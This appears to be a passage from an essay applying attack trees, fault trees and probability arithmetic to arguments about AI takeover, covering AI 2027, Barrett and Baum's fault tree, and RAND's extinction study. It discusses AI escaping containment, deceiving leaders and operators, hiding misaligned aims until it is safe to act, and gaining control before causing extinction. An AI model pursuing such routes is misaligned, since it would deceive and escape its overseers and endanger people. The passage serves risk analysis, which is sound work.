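The same questions work on a single step of a scenario. When China steals OpenBrain's model in *AI 2027*, the asset is the file of weights, the adversary is a state intelligence service, the entry points are the company's computers and staff, and the defences are the company's security as of February 2027. Max Harms's doubts about the step mostly concern the adversary's motive. The bare claim that a misaligned AI would take over includes an asset (control of the world) and an adversary, but no entry points or defences.

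### Opening a safe

Schneier's first example is a safe. Burglars can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly so that they can open it later. They can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner. Eavesdropping, one way to get it from the owner, is an AND node because the burglars must both listen to the owner's conversations and get the owner to say the combination.

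Schneier prices a bribe at $20,000, and $60,000 is the cost he associates with threats, presumably for hiring thugs. Suppose the other lowest entries cost the amounts shown here:

- Open the safe (OR): $10,000
  - Pick the lock: $30,000
  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from the owner (OR): $20,000
      - Threaten the owner: $60,000
      - Blackmail the owner: $100,000
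      - Bribe the owner: $20,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): $60,000
        - Listen to the owner's conversations: $20,000
        - Get the owner to say the combination: $40,000
  - Cut the safe open: $10,000
  - Have the safe installed badly: $100,000

The analyst estimates costs only for the lowest entries in the tree and works upwards, adding the costs at an AND node and taking the cheapest branch at an OR node. Eavesdropping requires two steps, at $20,000 and $40,000, so it costs $60,000. Bribing the owner costs $20,000, less than any other way of getting the combination from the owner and less than looking for a written copy, so learning the combination costs $20,000. Cutting the safe open costs $10,000, which makes it the cheapest attack overall.

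Burglars without special equipment cannot pick the lock or cut the safe open, so their cheapest attack is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. Schneier imagines raising that person's pay, which increases the price of a successful bribe to $80,000. The burglars would then switch to threats, which cost $60,000, so the cheapest attack becomes only $40,000 more expensive. The pay rise makes no difference against burglars with cutting tools, because they would cut the safe open either way.

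The branches of an attack tree that matter depend on the attacker. Organised criminals might resort to blackmail, but bored graduate students probably won't. If the safe in Schneier's example holds $100,000, he would ignore any attack that costs that much or more.

Bruce Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts e-mail. Its users generally worried about the length of their encryption keys, but the tree included much easier ways to read somebody's mail than breaking the encryption, so longer keys would have made little difference. Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way. Someone might work hard to show that an AI could never talk its guards into releasing it, and overlook the possibility that people would willingly give it authority because it is useful, as companies and officials do in *AI 2027*.

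The lowest entries in an attack tree also list the assumptions that a system's security depends on. PGP's security might depend, for example, on nobody being able to bribe its programmers. Schneier's (1998) patent for the idea, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, adds that an analyst can develop a branch before the attack is possible. If the attack becomes possible later, the analyst has already worked out what follows. That would suit arguments about AI, where many branches depend on abilities that no system has yet.

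An attack tree leaves out the order of events. Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees*, which gave the diagrams a mathematical definition, treats an attack as a collection of steps with no order in time. A stepwise scenario is roughly one such collection with dates and everybody's reactions added. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of the model is a large part of the reason the committee votes to continue. Both events could sit under an AND node, but the tree wouldn't show that the theft influenced the vote.

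### Putting in probabilities

Analysts can put probabilities on the lowest entries instead of costs. If the steps are independent, meaning that one happening makes the others no more or less likely, there are two rules:

- AND: multiply the probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × …
- OR: work out the chance that every branch fails and subtract it from one, 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Three necessary steps with an 80% chance each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Three alternative routes with a 20% chance each give 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%.

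Real events are often not independent. Suppose that two AI companies each have a 10% chance of losing a model to thieves this year. Independence would give a 1% chance that both lose one and a 19% chance that at least one does. Now suppose that both use the same contractor, that there is a 5% chance of thieves getting into the contractor's systems, and that this would open both companies. Each company's total risk is still 10%, so the remaining risk, in a year when the contractor is safe, is about 5.3% each. The results change a good deal:

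| How the two thefts are related | Both happen (AND) | At least one happens (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Shared contractor | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| One never happens without the other | 10% | 10% |
| They never happen together | 0% | 20% |

A shared cause makes the AND result more than five times as large and the OR result somewhat smaller. The calculation for an AND node should use the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. Once thieves have robbed one of these companies, the chance that they rob the other is about 53%, and 10% × 53% gives the correct 5.3%. The same method applies to the steps in an AI scenario. A company might normally be unlikely to ignore warnings about its AI, but quite likely to ignore them just after a rival has stolen its best model.

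A step that appears in two branches can cause a related error. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing a password and must then complete either of two further steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The attack's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. An analyst who draws two complete routes, each with its own theft, and treats them as independent will get about 44%.

Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when analysts can safely pass a value up a tree in this way. Combining a step with the result of a choice must give the same value as combining the step with each option and then choosing. Minimum cost meets this condition because adding the same sum to both options doesn't change which is cheaper. The OR rule for probabilities doesn't, as the password example shows. For diagrams with shared steps, even questions about cost can be hard to answer. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*,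 Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) studied how much damage an attacker could do on a given budget. They gave a fast method for true trees but proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

### The branch nobody drew

Listing all the attacks in a tree is a bigger problem than doing the arithmetic. Shostack's textbook *Threat Modeling* (2014) gives the example of a burglar who pours liquid nitrogen on a safe and hits it with a hammer. Drawing a tree may prompt an analyst to ask how someone could open the safe without the combination, but it may never lead them to this answer. The diagram doesn't show how many branches a node should have, so Shostack asks, "how do you know that you're done?"

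An omission can distort the result in either direction. A missing branch under an OR node makes the estimate too low. If an analyst lists ten routes with a 0.1% chance each but forgets one with a 5% chance, the estimate is about 1% when it should be about 6%. A missing condition under an AND node makes the estimate too high. Writers on AI dispute which kind of omission is more common in arguments about takeover.

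Shostack and Schneier offer partial remedies. Shostack suggests asking at every node whether the same thing could happen another way, and using a ready-made structure for the top branches, such as the stages of a product's life from design to disposal. He also recommends marking blocked attacks instead of deleting them, so others can see that somebody considered them. Schneier advises giving the tree to another person, who adds what they can think of, and repeating this for months if necessary.

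Outsiders seem to be better at adding branches to an attack tree than at arranging them. Shostack describes a team that drew trees of threats to American elections. The team collected a very large set of problems from published work, brainstorming and its own research, but failed to sort them into a tree as a group, so individuals had to do it.

Nuclear engineers ran into the completeness problem earlier, with fault trees. A fault tree has the same structure as an attack tree, but with an accident at the top and equipment failures and human mistakes beneath it. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that in 1972 the engineering professor Norman Rasmussen proposed using fault trees to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme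 of the time, reported that the project involved sixty scientists and cost three million dollars.

NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an article by Tom Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains what went wrong with the 1975 study. The Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for the study, also promoted nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. The study's probability estimates could be realistic only if there was enough data and the engineers could imagine the important sequences leading to a meltdown. There was little data, yet the executive summary presented very low probabilities with great confidence.

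Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the new regulator asked a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and complained that the summary's soothing tone hid the uncertainty. The regulator disavowed the summary and told its staff to use such techniques with caution.

Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks of cooling water and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. Official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the regulator's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect.

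The list of routes was more reliable than the total probability. One accident can confirm that a branch belonged on the tree, but it is weak evidence of how many others the engineers missed. Wellock thinks the method became more useful once people no longer had to use it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies, and engineers could use it to make them safer.

Fixed probabilities suit accidents better than adversaries, because adversaries respond to defenses. Strengthening a reactor's pump doesn't make its valves more likely to fail, but a burglar who can't bribe the owner turns to threats. Arguments about AI takeover usually involve both. A misaligned AI might choose its route as a burglar does, while its developers' carelessness is more like a faulty valve.

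### A fault tree for AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster caused by superintelligent AI. They start from a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself over and over. Six conditions must all hold:

1. A self-improving AI can in fact become superintelligent.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, and the AI gains an advantage large enough to dominate the world.
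4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

They assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. Some boxes in the diagram represent interventions, such as review boards that could stop risky projects, and arrows link these to the events they might prevent.

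The tree makes disagreements easy to locate. Conditions 4 to 6 are included because Barrett and Baum assume, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to an AI isn't in itself a catastrophe, though they recognise that others will disagree. A reader who thinks losing control is catastrophic needs only the first three conditions. If every condition had an independent 50% chance, this change in the definition of catastrophe would raise its probability from about 1.6% to 12.5%.

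The choice between AND and OR gates matters as much. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail or if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they restate this as a system taking off and then escaping containment, which is an AND. If each failure has an independent 50% chance, the OR reading gives a 75% chance of containment failing and the AND reading gives 25%. Shostack warns that people often misread trees in this way. Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum can't tell whether a catastrophe requires safety measures to fail both before and during takeoff or whether one failure is enough, so they label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest calculating it both ways.

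They also add a box marked "other" wherever they suspect they have missed something. For making an AI's goals safe, they list mathematical proof before launch, training by reward and punishment while the AI improves itself, and "other", although they knew of no other prominent attempts. Ten years later, companies train their chatbots on human ratings before release and well before any takeoff, so the most widely used method arguably belongs under "other". An "other" box reminds readers that the list is incomplete, but it contains no specific methods from which to estimate its probability.

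A scenario can supply detail that the tree lacks. In discussing why developers might skip containment, Barrett and Baum spend only part of one sentence on the possibility that people might want an AI to gain a decisive advantage. *AI 2027* describes how people come to hand over control across several years of story, and critics found much to dispute in that account.

### Risk models for frontier AI

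More recent work adds numerical estimates, mostly for near-term dangers such as cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes breaking a route to harm into steps that researchers can measure and linking an AI's test results to its effect on each step. Listing the steps can be informative even before anyone estimates a number. For example, analysts may find that human attackers usually get stuck at one step, so an AI that helps with that step matters far more than one that helps with the others.

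There is little historical data to base the numbers on, so at first they must come largely from experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on expert estimates for power plants, but its experts can draw on decades of operating experience.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes FAIR, a cybersecurity method in which analysts split a risk into measurable factors and run many random simulations to estimate the expected financial loss. Some researchers want to combine FAIR with Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities, which can represent the kind of dependence that made the shared contractor so important. The paper treats writing a coherent scenario as a precondition for good numbers.

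*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI adds to the expected harm from cyberattacks, and separates AI's effects on the success, number and targets of attacks. Suppose, in a made-up case, that criminals make 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for an expected loss of $10 million. If AI raises the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 10%, the expected loss is $30 million. The extra attempts multiply the loss by 1.5 and the higher success rate multiplies it by 2, so a defender who can work on only one of them might choose the success rate.

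The weak point is the quality of the inputs. If a model multiplies five factors and each could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction. The cyber study used language models to produce some of its estimates, describes this as experimental, and warns against basing decisions directly on the figures without further validation. The reactor study's 1975 summary had no such warning. The cyber study's companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), acknowledges as advisers Seth Baum, who helped draw the 2016 fault tree, and Nathan Siu, who worked on risk in the NRC's research office.

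Assigning numbers to a scenario doesn't help much when the scenario itself is doubtful. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a fictional account of sudden loss of control and reduces it to a hazard (a superintelligent AI), an event (the AI builds weapons) and a consequence (human extinction). This model identifies a possible intervention, halting development before the hazard exists. The paper concedes that some readers may find the pathway unrealistic, but the three-step model leaves out the mechanisms they would need to judge whether it is.

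Scenarios are also part of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can adopt to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which applies only to the most advanced models, companies commit to identifying a model's serious large-scale risks and writing scenarios for each one. They then gather information, test the AI, and model and estimate each risk before deciding whether it is acceptable. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect for new models in August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission starting in August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may influence expectations well beyond Europe.

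A company that signs has to name some routes to harm before it can report that a risk is small, and a regulator can ask about missing routes. But the company writes the scenarios and also wants to release the model, which gives it an incentive much like the one the Atomic Energy Commission had when it commissioned the reactor study. It could write careful scenarios about dangers that its tests will rule out and omit a more awkward one.

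## One catastrophe story or many possible routes

Critics of AI takeover arguments can underestimate the risk if they rebut one published story and forget that there may be others. Suppose somebody shows that the plot of *AI 2027* breaks down in 2028. One reader might conclude that takeover is much less likely than she thought, while another might not change his mind, because he took the plot as one example and expects a capable AI to find a different route.

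### Multiplying the steps

The route to AI takeover through power-seeking has about six steps, from unintended goals to lasting control. If a reader gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 12% chance, even though she thinks every step is likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has estimated the risk of AI catastrophe this way, by multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises.

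Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, thinks people who reason this way often arrive at estimates that are far too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whose estimate Yudkowsky had used as a bad example, quotes his explanation and replies to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

Part of the trouble, which also affects attack trees, is that people treat the steps as unrelated. Even people who try to account for the earlier steps find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if those steps had happened. Yudkowsky suspected that the election forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake when he split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump won, into six stages.

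The error can be large, as a made-up example shows. A forecaster thinks a candidate has an 80% chance of being a novelty act, with a 30% chance of passing each of six stages, and a 20% chance of being a serious contender, with a 90% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is 42%. If the forecaster uses 42% for every stage, she gets about a 0.5% chance that he passes all six. The correct figure is about 11%, because a candidate who has passed several stages is almost certainly a serious contender. Similarly, if an AI company has already ignored clear warnings, competition is probably fierce, and officials are then more likely to hand over authority too.

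People also avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic who wants a low number can get one by splitting a conclusion into more steps. Someone who never goes above 95% for a single step will reach at most 29% after 24 steps. To reach 90%, they would have to give every step about 99.6%, which feels absurdly confident.

Kaufman accepted these warnings but denied that his estimate had gone wrong. He had been estimating whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work for him, and his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well. For example, he thought it unlikely that a simulated copy of him would be too expensive to run, because a society that got that far would have very cheap computers. He admitted a fault in his first version, where the categories marked "other" added up to a 75% chance of failure.

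Kaufman also pointed out that businesses routinely use the method to estimate how many people will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the overall figure. But a shop can measure its conditional probabilities by counting how many people who put something in a basket went on to pay, whereas there are no such counts for how often officials would give up control after an AI company ignored a warning.

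*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) uses AI takeover as its example and claims that multiplying conditional probabilities gives answers that are systematically too low. The post puts 75% on its claims being largely correct. If that is right, the error is in the estimates people multiply, since the product is the probability of the conclusion when every step is necessary and each probability assumes the earlier steps. When some steps are optional, the product is only the probability of one story.

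### Steps with a substitute

Most steps of the takeover story do seem to be optional in this sense:

| Step in the story | Another way past it |
|---|---|
| The system acquires goals that nobody intended | Somebody gives it harmful goals on purpose |
| It decides to take power | People hand over power for convenience, and the system never has to seek it |
| Its developers see warnings and carry on | They see no warnings, or thieves are already running a copy |
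| Institutions give it authority | It pays or deceives individuals to act for it |
| No rival blocks it | It has no rival of similar ability |
| It can manage without people | It keeps people working for it |

If each step in the 70% story has a substitute that would work half the time the step fails, the chance of getting past each step rises from 70% to 85%, and the chance of reaching the ending rises from 12% to 38%.

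But a substitute route can also change the subject. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about two broad paths: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. Someone may argue that misaligned AI would take over and, when a critic refutes the first step, switch to a story about a terrorist using a chatbot. They may be right to worry about terrorists, but they have given up their original argument, and stopping the terrorist would take different measures.

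### Survival as the narrow target

Nate Soares (2022), who also works at MIRI, reversed the calculation in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He thinks survival is the narrow outcome, although people had assumed he thought catastrophe was. In his view, survival requires a strategy for deploying AGI that keeps anyone from destroying the world with it, a solution to the technical alignment problem, and AI organisations whose internal politics allow them to act safely. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all three would be one in eight. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting deliberate misuse.

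Soares anticipated the charge that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, since he too was multiplying moderate probabilities. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. He rated that competence low and cited the American response to Covid-19, when, as he tells it, the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He also accepted that adding more conditions cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence.

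That concession makes his argument depend mostly on one judgement, how competent humanity will turn out to be. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will be competent enough to clear every hurdle, the chance of survival is at least 10%, whether the list contains three hurdles or thirty. Soares names a rapid improvement in humanity's competence about AGI as what could lower his confidence. A critic might change his mind by showing that governments and companies handle dangerous technology better than he believes, but disputing the hurdles one at a time won't change it much.

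An online dialogue between two invented characters, one of them a pessimist, uses image generators to test the idea of many separate hurdles. Somebody could once have argued that no program would make pictures people enjoy, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right, and each looks like a separate chance to fail. Yet good image generators exist, so the problems can't have been independent. A reader replied that nobody had to get everything right first time. Early image generators were terrible, and their makers could improve them gradually because a bad picture does little harm.

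So Soares's side also needs to claim that AI developers won't have enough minor failures to learn from before a disastrous one. A scenario can test this claim, because its author has to decide what goes wrong before the disaster and how the developers respond. Another reader of the dialogue suggested checking whether the team prevents problems or notices them only after they appear. A team that keeps noticing problems late will probably notice the next one late too, whereas a team that has prevented small problems gives some reason to hope that it will prevent a large one.

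### Predicting the winner without the moves

Some pessimists say they don't need to describe a route to catastrophe, and compare the situation to chess. A spectator can predict that a beginner will lose to a grandmaster without predicting any of the moves. If the spectator also guesses that the grandmaster will win the queen by move fifteen, and a critic shows that the beginner could have saved it, the prediction that the beginner will lose is just as sound.

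Chess players can put a number on such a forecast. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above the opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 99% of the available points. The spectator can trust that figure because the ratings are based on earlier games under the same rules and both players start with the same pieces.

The chess comparison is a good reply to a critic who attacks one clever move in a takeover story, but it is weaker as an argument that takeover will happen. A chess player's rating comes from earlier games, and no AI has such a record against humanity. People also start with an advantage because they own the power stations, chip factories and armies, and a grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player. Finally, we already know that chess opponents are trying to beat each other, so the comparison does not show that an AI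 would have goals that bring it into conflict with people.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives some reasons to expect a large gap in skill between AI and people. Software improves with more computing power, for example, and engineers can optimise an AI for mathematics or engineering, which evolution never did for the human brain. The article lists many such advantages and argues that any one of them would be enough for an AI that can do science to outperform people quickly. The argument from many routes is strongest here, because refuting one advantage leaves the others intact.

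But the advantages all support just one of the four premises in one summary of the pessimists' case. The first three are that, unless somebody makes a breakthrough first, AIs that don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can, the AIs people build won't value human survival, and those AIs will soon be capable enough to succeed. The fourth is that ruin is very likely if no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is likely to come in time. A hundred separate advantages would make the premise about capability nearly certain, but they wouldn't make the other three any more likely.

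Skill also helps only where a win is possible. Even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a competent player at noughts and crosses. A sceptic can therefore accept that an AI would be far more skilled than people and still ask whether it has any way to win.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 a team at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether AI could drive humans extinct. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat", which one convincing scenario would disprove. They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for AI to kill them all.

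The team counted only outcomes in which every human being died. They asked whether an AI could cause this through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate, and set aside whether it would want to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the findings on each. Despite the title, the exercise was an analysis of scenarios with no opposing players.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. They considered a government that builds AI into its launch decisions, an AI that deceives leaders with propaganda or false technical data, and an AI that breaks into the control systems at a future time when safeguards are weak. But even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The warheads couldn't reach everybody directly, the fires would produce less ash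 than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough weapons to irradiate all the farmland.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would shut themselves off. The AI would have to hunt them down after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. It would also need human helpers or capable robots from the start. The team couldn't rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely.

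In the climate case, the team concluded that ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says AI's role in it is unclear.

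The cases that failed or stalled did so at different steps. It is fairly easy to imagine an AI helping to start a nuclear war, but the weapons wouldn't kill everyone. The gases could, but the account of how an AI would bring this about is missing, because somebody would have to build and supply chemical plants on an enormous scale for years without an inspector or a scientist noticing. A stepwise scenario would have to start with what monitoring would detect in the first year and who would explain it away.

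The team also worked out four things that an AI would need in any of the cases:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to stay undetected;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintenance.

Without all four, they concluded, the attempt would fail. They thought extinction could not happen by accident in any of the three cases, and that even an actor who wanted it would face major constraints. Vermeer says it would be very hard for AI to kill us all, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

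The team recognised that looking at the cases one at a time may understate the danger. An adversary could combine methods, and a disease would not need to be so lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres. If three disasters each left 1% of people alive, and surviving one did not affect the chance of surviving another, about 8,000 of today's eight billion people would survive all three. That is close to the few thousand that the team thought might be enough for recovery. The true number would probably be larger, because people on a remote island, for example, are likely to escape several disasters for the same reason. The team added that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

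Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people shouldn't give up benefits they care a great deal about to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather cut the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic monitoring and invest in AI safety research. The first three measures close routes to catastrophe one by one, which makes sense if there are only a few. Someone who believes an AI would use a route we haven't thought of will expect much less from them.

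### An AI that need not hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats of human extinction, answered RAND a month later. It objected that the team never explained why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argued that RAND had misunderstood how anyone takes power, because conquerors rarely kill all the people they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, which the Observatory put at roughly 0.01% of the population. It argued that an AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. In a reply to a reader, a representative said that the AI would have billions of years.

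The point about time is good because the limits RAND found on disease depend on speed. The AI has to reach the last survivors before the machinery it depends on stops. An AI already in charge could keep society running, build robots, and act only when it no longer needed people, as the AI systems in *AI 2027* do.

Rotterdam is a weaker argument. German troops had already been fighting in the Netherlands for days before the bombing, and the Dutch could see who would occupy the country if they gave in. An AI would need a substitute for that army. The Observatory suggests manipulation through the media, or hacking banks and then hiring people, but it describes how an AI might do this in only a sentence or two. It also admits that such scenarios are speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove them.

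So under the reply's argument, extinction would be easier to cause once an AI has control, but the reply doesn't cover how the AI would get control. One commenter said the Observatory would have benefited from giving a concrete example, and another asked whether the first step should be to name a strategy that RAND had missed. A third pointed out that RAND had deliberately considered only methods that could cause extinction. That limit is reasonable if readers take the result to address only whether an AI could kill everyone with one of these methods. The Observatory is right that the result doesn't show whether people could lose control.

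The Observatory found the full report more worrying than Vermeer's short summary. It noted that the RAND team treated deception of leaders and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, even though neither would cause human extinction. It agreed with the team's decision to focus on what an AI could do rather than on its motives.

### Slow accumulation

RAND's cases all depend on a deliberate plan. Disaster could also build up over decades without any single decisive event. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas argue against concentrating on catastrophes that kill everyone at once, because slower, indirect paths to the same end are just as deadly and potentially more likely. They want researchers to study weaknesses in human societies as well as outside dangers. The first of Christiano's 2019 stories, in which AI gets very good at improving whatever people can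 measure, is one such slow path.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that catastrophe does not require hostility or an explicit intention to harm people. They describe four pathways that can interact: misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and competition to deploy AI. They think the severity of a catastrophe depends partly on whether societies keep the capacity to recover. A RAND team concluded that extinction would require intent, but much of the apparent conflict arises because Sienicki and Sienicki also count irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human power as catastrophes.

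RAND's experts disagree in a similar way. According to The Debrief, Welburn and Kalra told a panel that AI is not currently an irreversible threat, and Kalra stressed how resilient humans have been. Boudreaux and Alstott thought AI does threaten humanity's future, and noted that extinction isn't the only catastrophe it could cause. Two people who seem to disagree about AI may only have different outcomes in mind, so they should settle which outcome they mean before writing out the steps that lead to it.

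A slow story is harder to refute at a single point, because it doesn't depend on any one event. It usually lacks an explanation of why people never turn back. Suppose society has a 10% chance each year of noticing the drift and reversing it. Over thirty years, the chance that it never does is only about 4%. Now suppose this chance starts at 10% and halves every year, because the people who could do the work themselves retire and every institution comes to depend on the machines. Then the chance that society never turns back is about 81%.

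A slow story depends almost entirely on that decline, so its writer has to show it happening. It helps to pick one institution, such as a tax office or a hospital, and ask for each year of the story who could still run it without AI and how long the switch would take. The writer of a sudden takeover doesn't need to explain why nobody corrects course over decades, but has to explain how an AI acquires the means to win so quickly.

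### After a story breaks

An objection to one step of a catastrophe story may rule out a single route or many, depending on the step. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out optimists' arguments as chains of claims. One is that language models offer no meaningful help with biological weapons beyond ordinary sources of information, and that building such weapons takes practical expertise AI can't supply. If true, this rules out one route. Another is that AI will still depend on human infrastructure when it becomes superintelligent, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive. If true, this rules out every route to extinction in which the AI brings down the society that maintains it.

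A critic should therefore look for the step that the known routes share. The Observatory's point about time answers the second chain, since a patient AI would let civilisation stand until it could manage without people. The critic can reply that robots able to maintain power stations and chip factories are a long way off, and both sides can then look at progress in robotics. If the critic had only shown that the biological weapon in *AI 2027* wouldn't work, the defender could have quickly replaced it with another weapon.

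Refuting several stories about AI takeover is stronger evidence against the danger than refuting one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that takeover is a real danger. They also think a careful story about it would survive expert criticism half the time if the danger is real, and a tenth of the time if it isn't. If one story fails, their belief should fall from 50% to about 36%. If five fail, it should fall to about 5%. These figures assume that the stories are independent, but five authors who have all read the same blog posts may share one bad step. Refuting all five stories would then be hardly stronger evidence than refuting one.

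A defender who answers that there are other routes to catastrophe needs to support that claim. At a minimum, they should write out one other route, in as much detail as the original, that doesn't rely on the step the critic refuted. If they can't, they should lower their confidence, though they needn't abandon the view, since people sometimes fail to foresee real dangers. If they can only say that something smarter than us would think of something, they are relying on the chess comparison, and they need to explain what the starting position is and why the AI is playing against us. The defender should also stop using the refuted story to persuade people.

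Sceptics could do some of this work themselves. A commenter on the Observatory's reply suggested asking them roughly how many people an AI could kill at most, and then whether the plan they have in mind is the best they can think of. If they try to improve the plan and keep failing at the same step, they can argue in public that this step is the obstacle. Sceptics who keep finding improvements may want to reconsider their view.

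Some defenders have a good reason not to list routes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to produce fewer concrete scenarios, because they focus on preventing superintelligence or aligning it. Someone who wants to halt development doesn't need to know which route an AI would take, since halting would close every route that begins with a superintelligent system. They do need to show that the danger justifies a halt, and a vague list of possibilities may not persuade people who value what AI could do.

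Anyone who proposes something short of a halt has to be more specific about the routes to disaster. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) warns that measures against one scenario may make another worse. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies could keep them away from terrorists, but could also help a small group to concentrate power. Wide distribution has the opposite effects. Someone who tells a minister to restrict access because there are many routes to disaster can expect the minister to ask which ones, and whether any of them starts with the government.

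## Writing out how AI development could go well

Optimists also need to explain the steps. The claim that researchers will solve alignment is a conclusion, just like the claim that a misaligned AI will take over. To turn it into a scenario, optimists have to say who finds a method, how those people can tell that it works, why the leading company has time to use it, why its rivals adopt it, and who decides what the aligned system should do.

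Kokotajlo doubted two of these steps in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, recorded in July 2026 and summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He thinks a capable misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so developers can't count on noticing and fixing each failure. He also expects safety to take time, much as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. He expects AI designs to change several times between today's systems and superintelligence, and expects developers to have to stop and redo their work several times. If they stopped four times for three months each, they would lose a year, while the leading company in *AI 2027* is only two months ahead.

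An optimist could reply that early failures will be visible and mild enough to learn from, or that the leading companies will agree to wait for one another. Both replies are claims about events, so a writer can put either one into a scenario and see what else would have to change. A success story is a scenario in which AI development goes well, written to test an optimistic claim or a plan.

### Earlier success stories

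In 2021, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published a sketch of how alignment might be solved with roughly the methods that companies already used. In it, developers train a system to imitate people who can consult copies of the system, and they examine its inner workings to check that its only goal is to do its current task. Nobody had tools that could do this check reliably. The sketch describes a technique but barely covers when it would arrive or how governments and competitors would behave.

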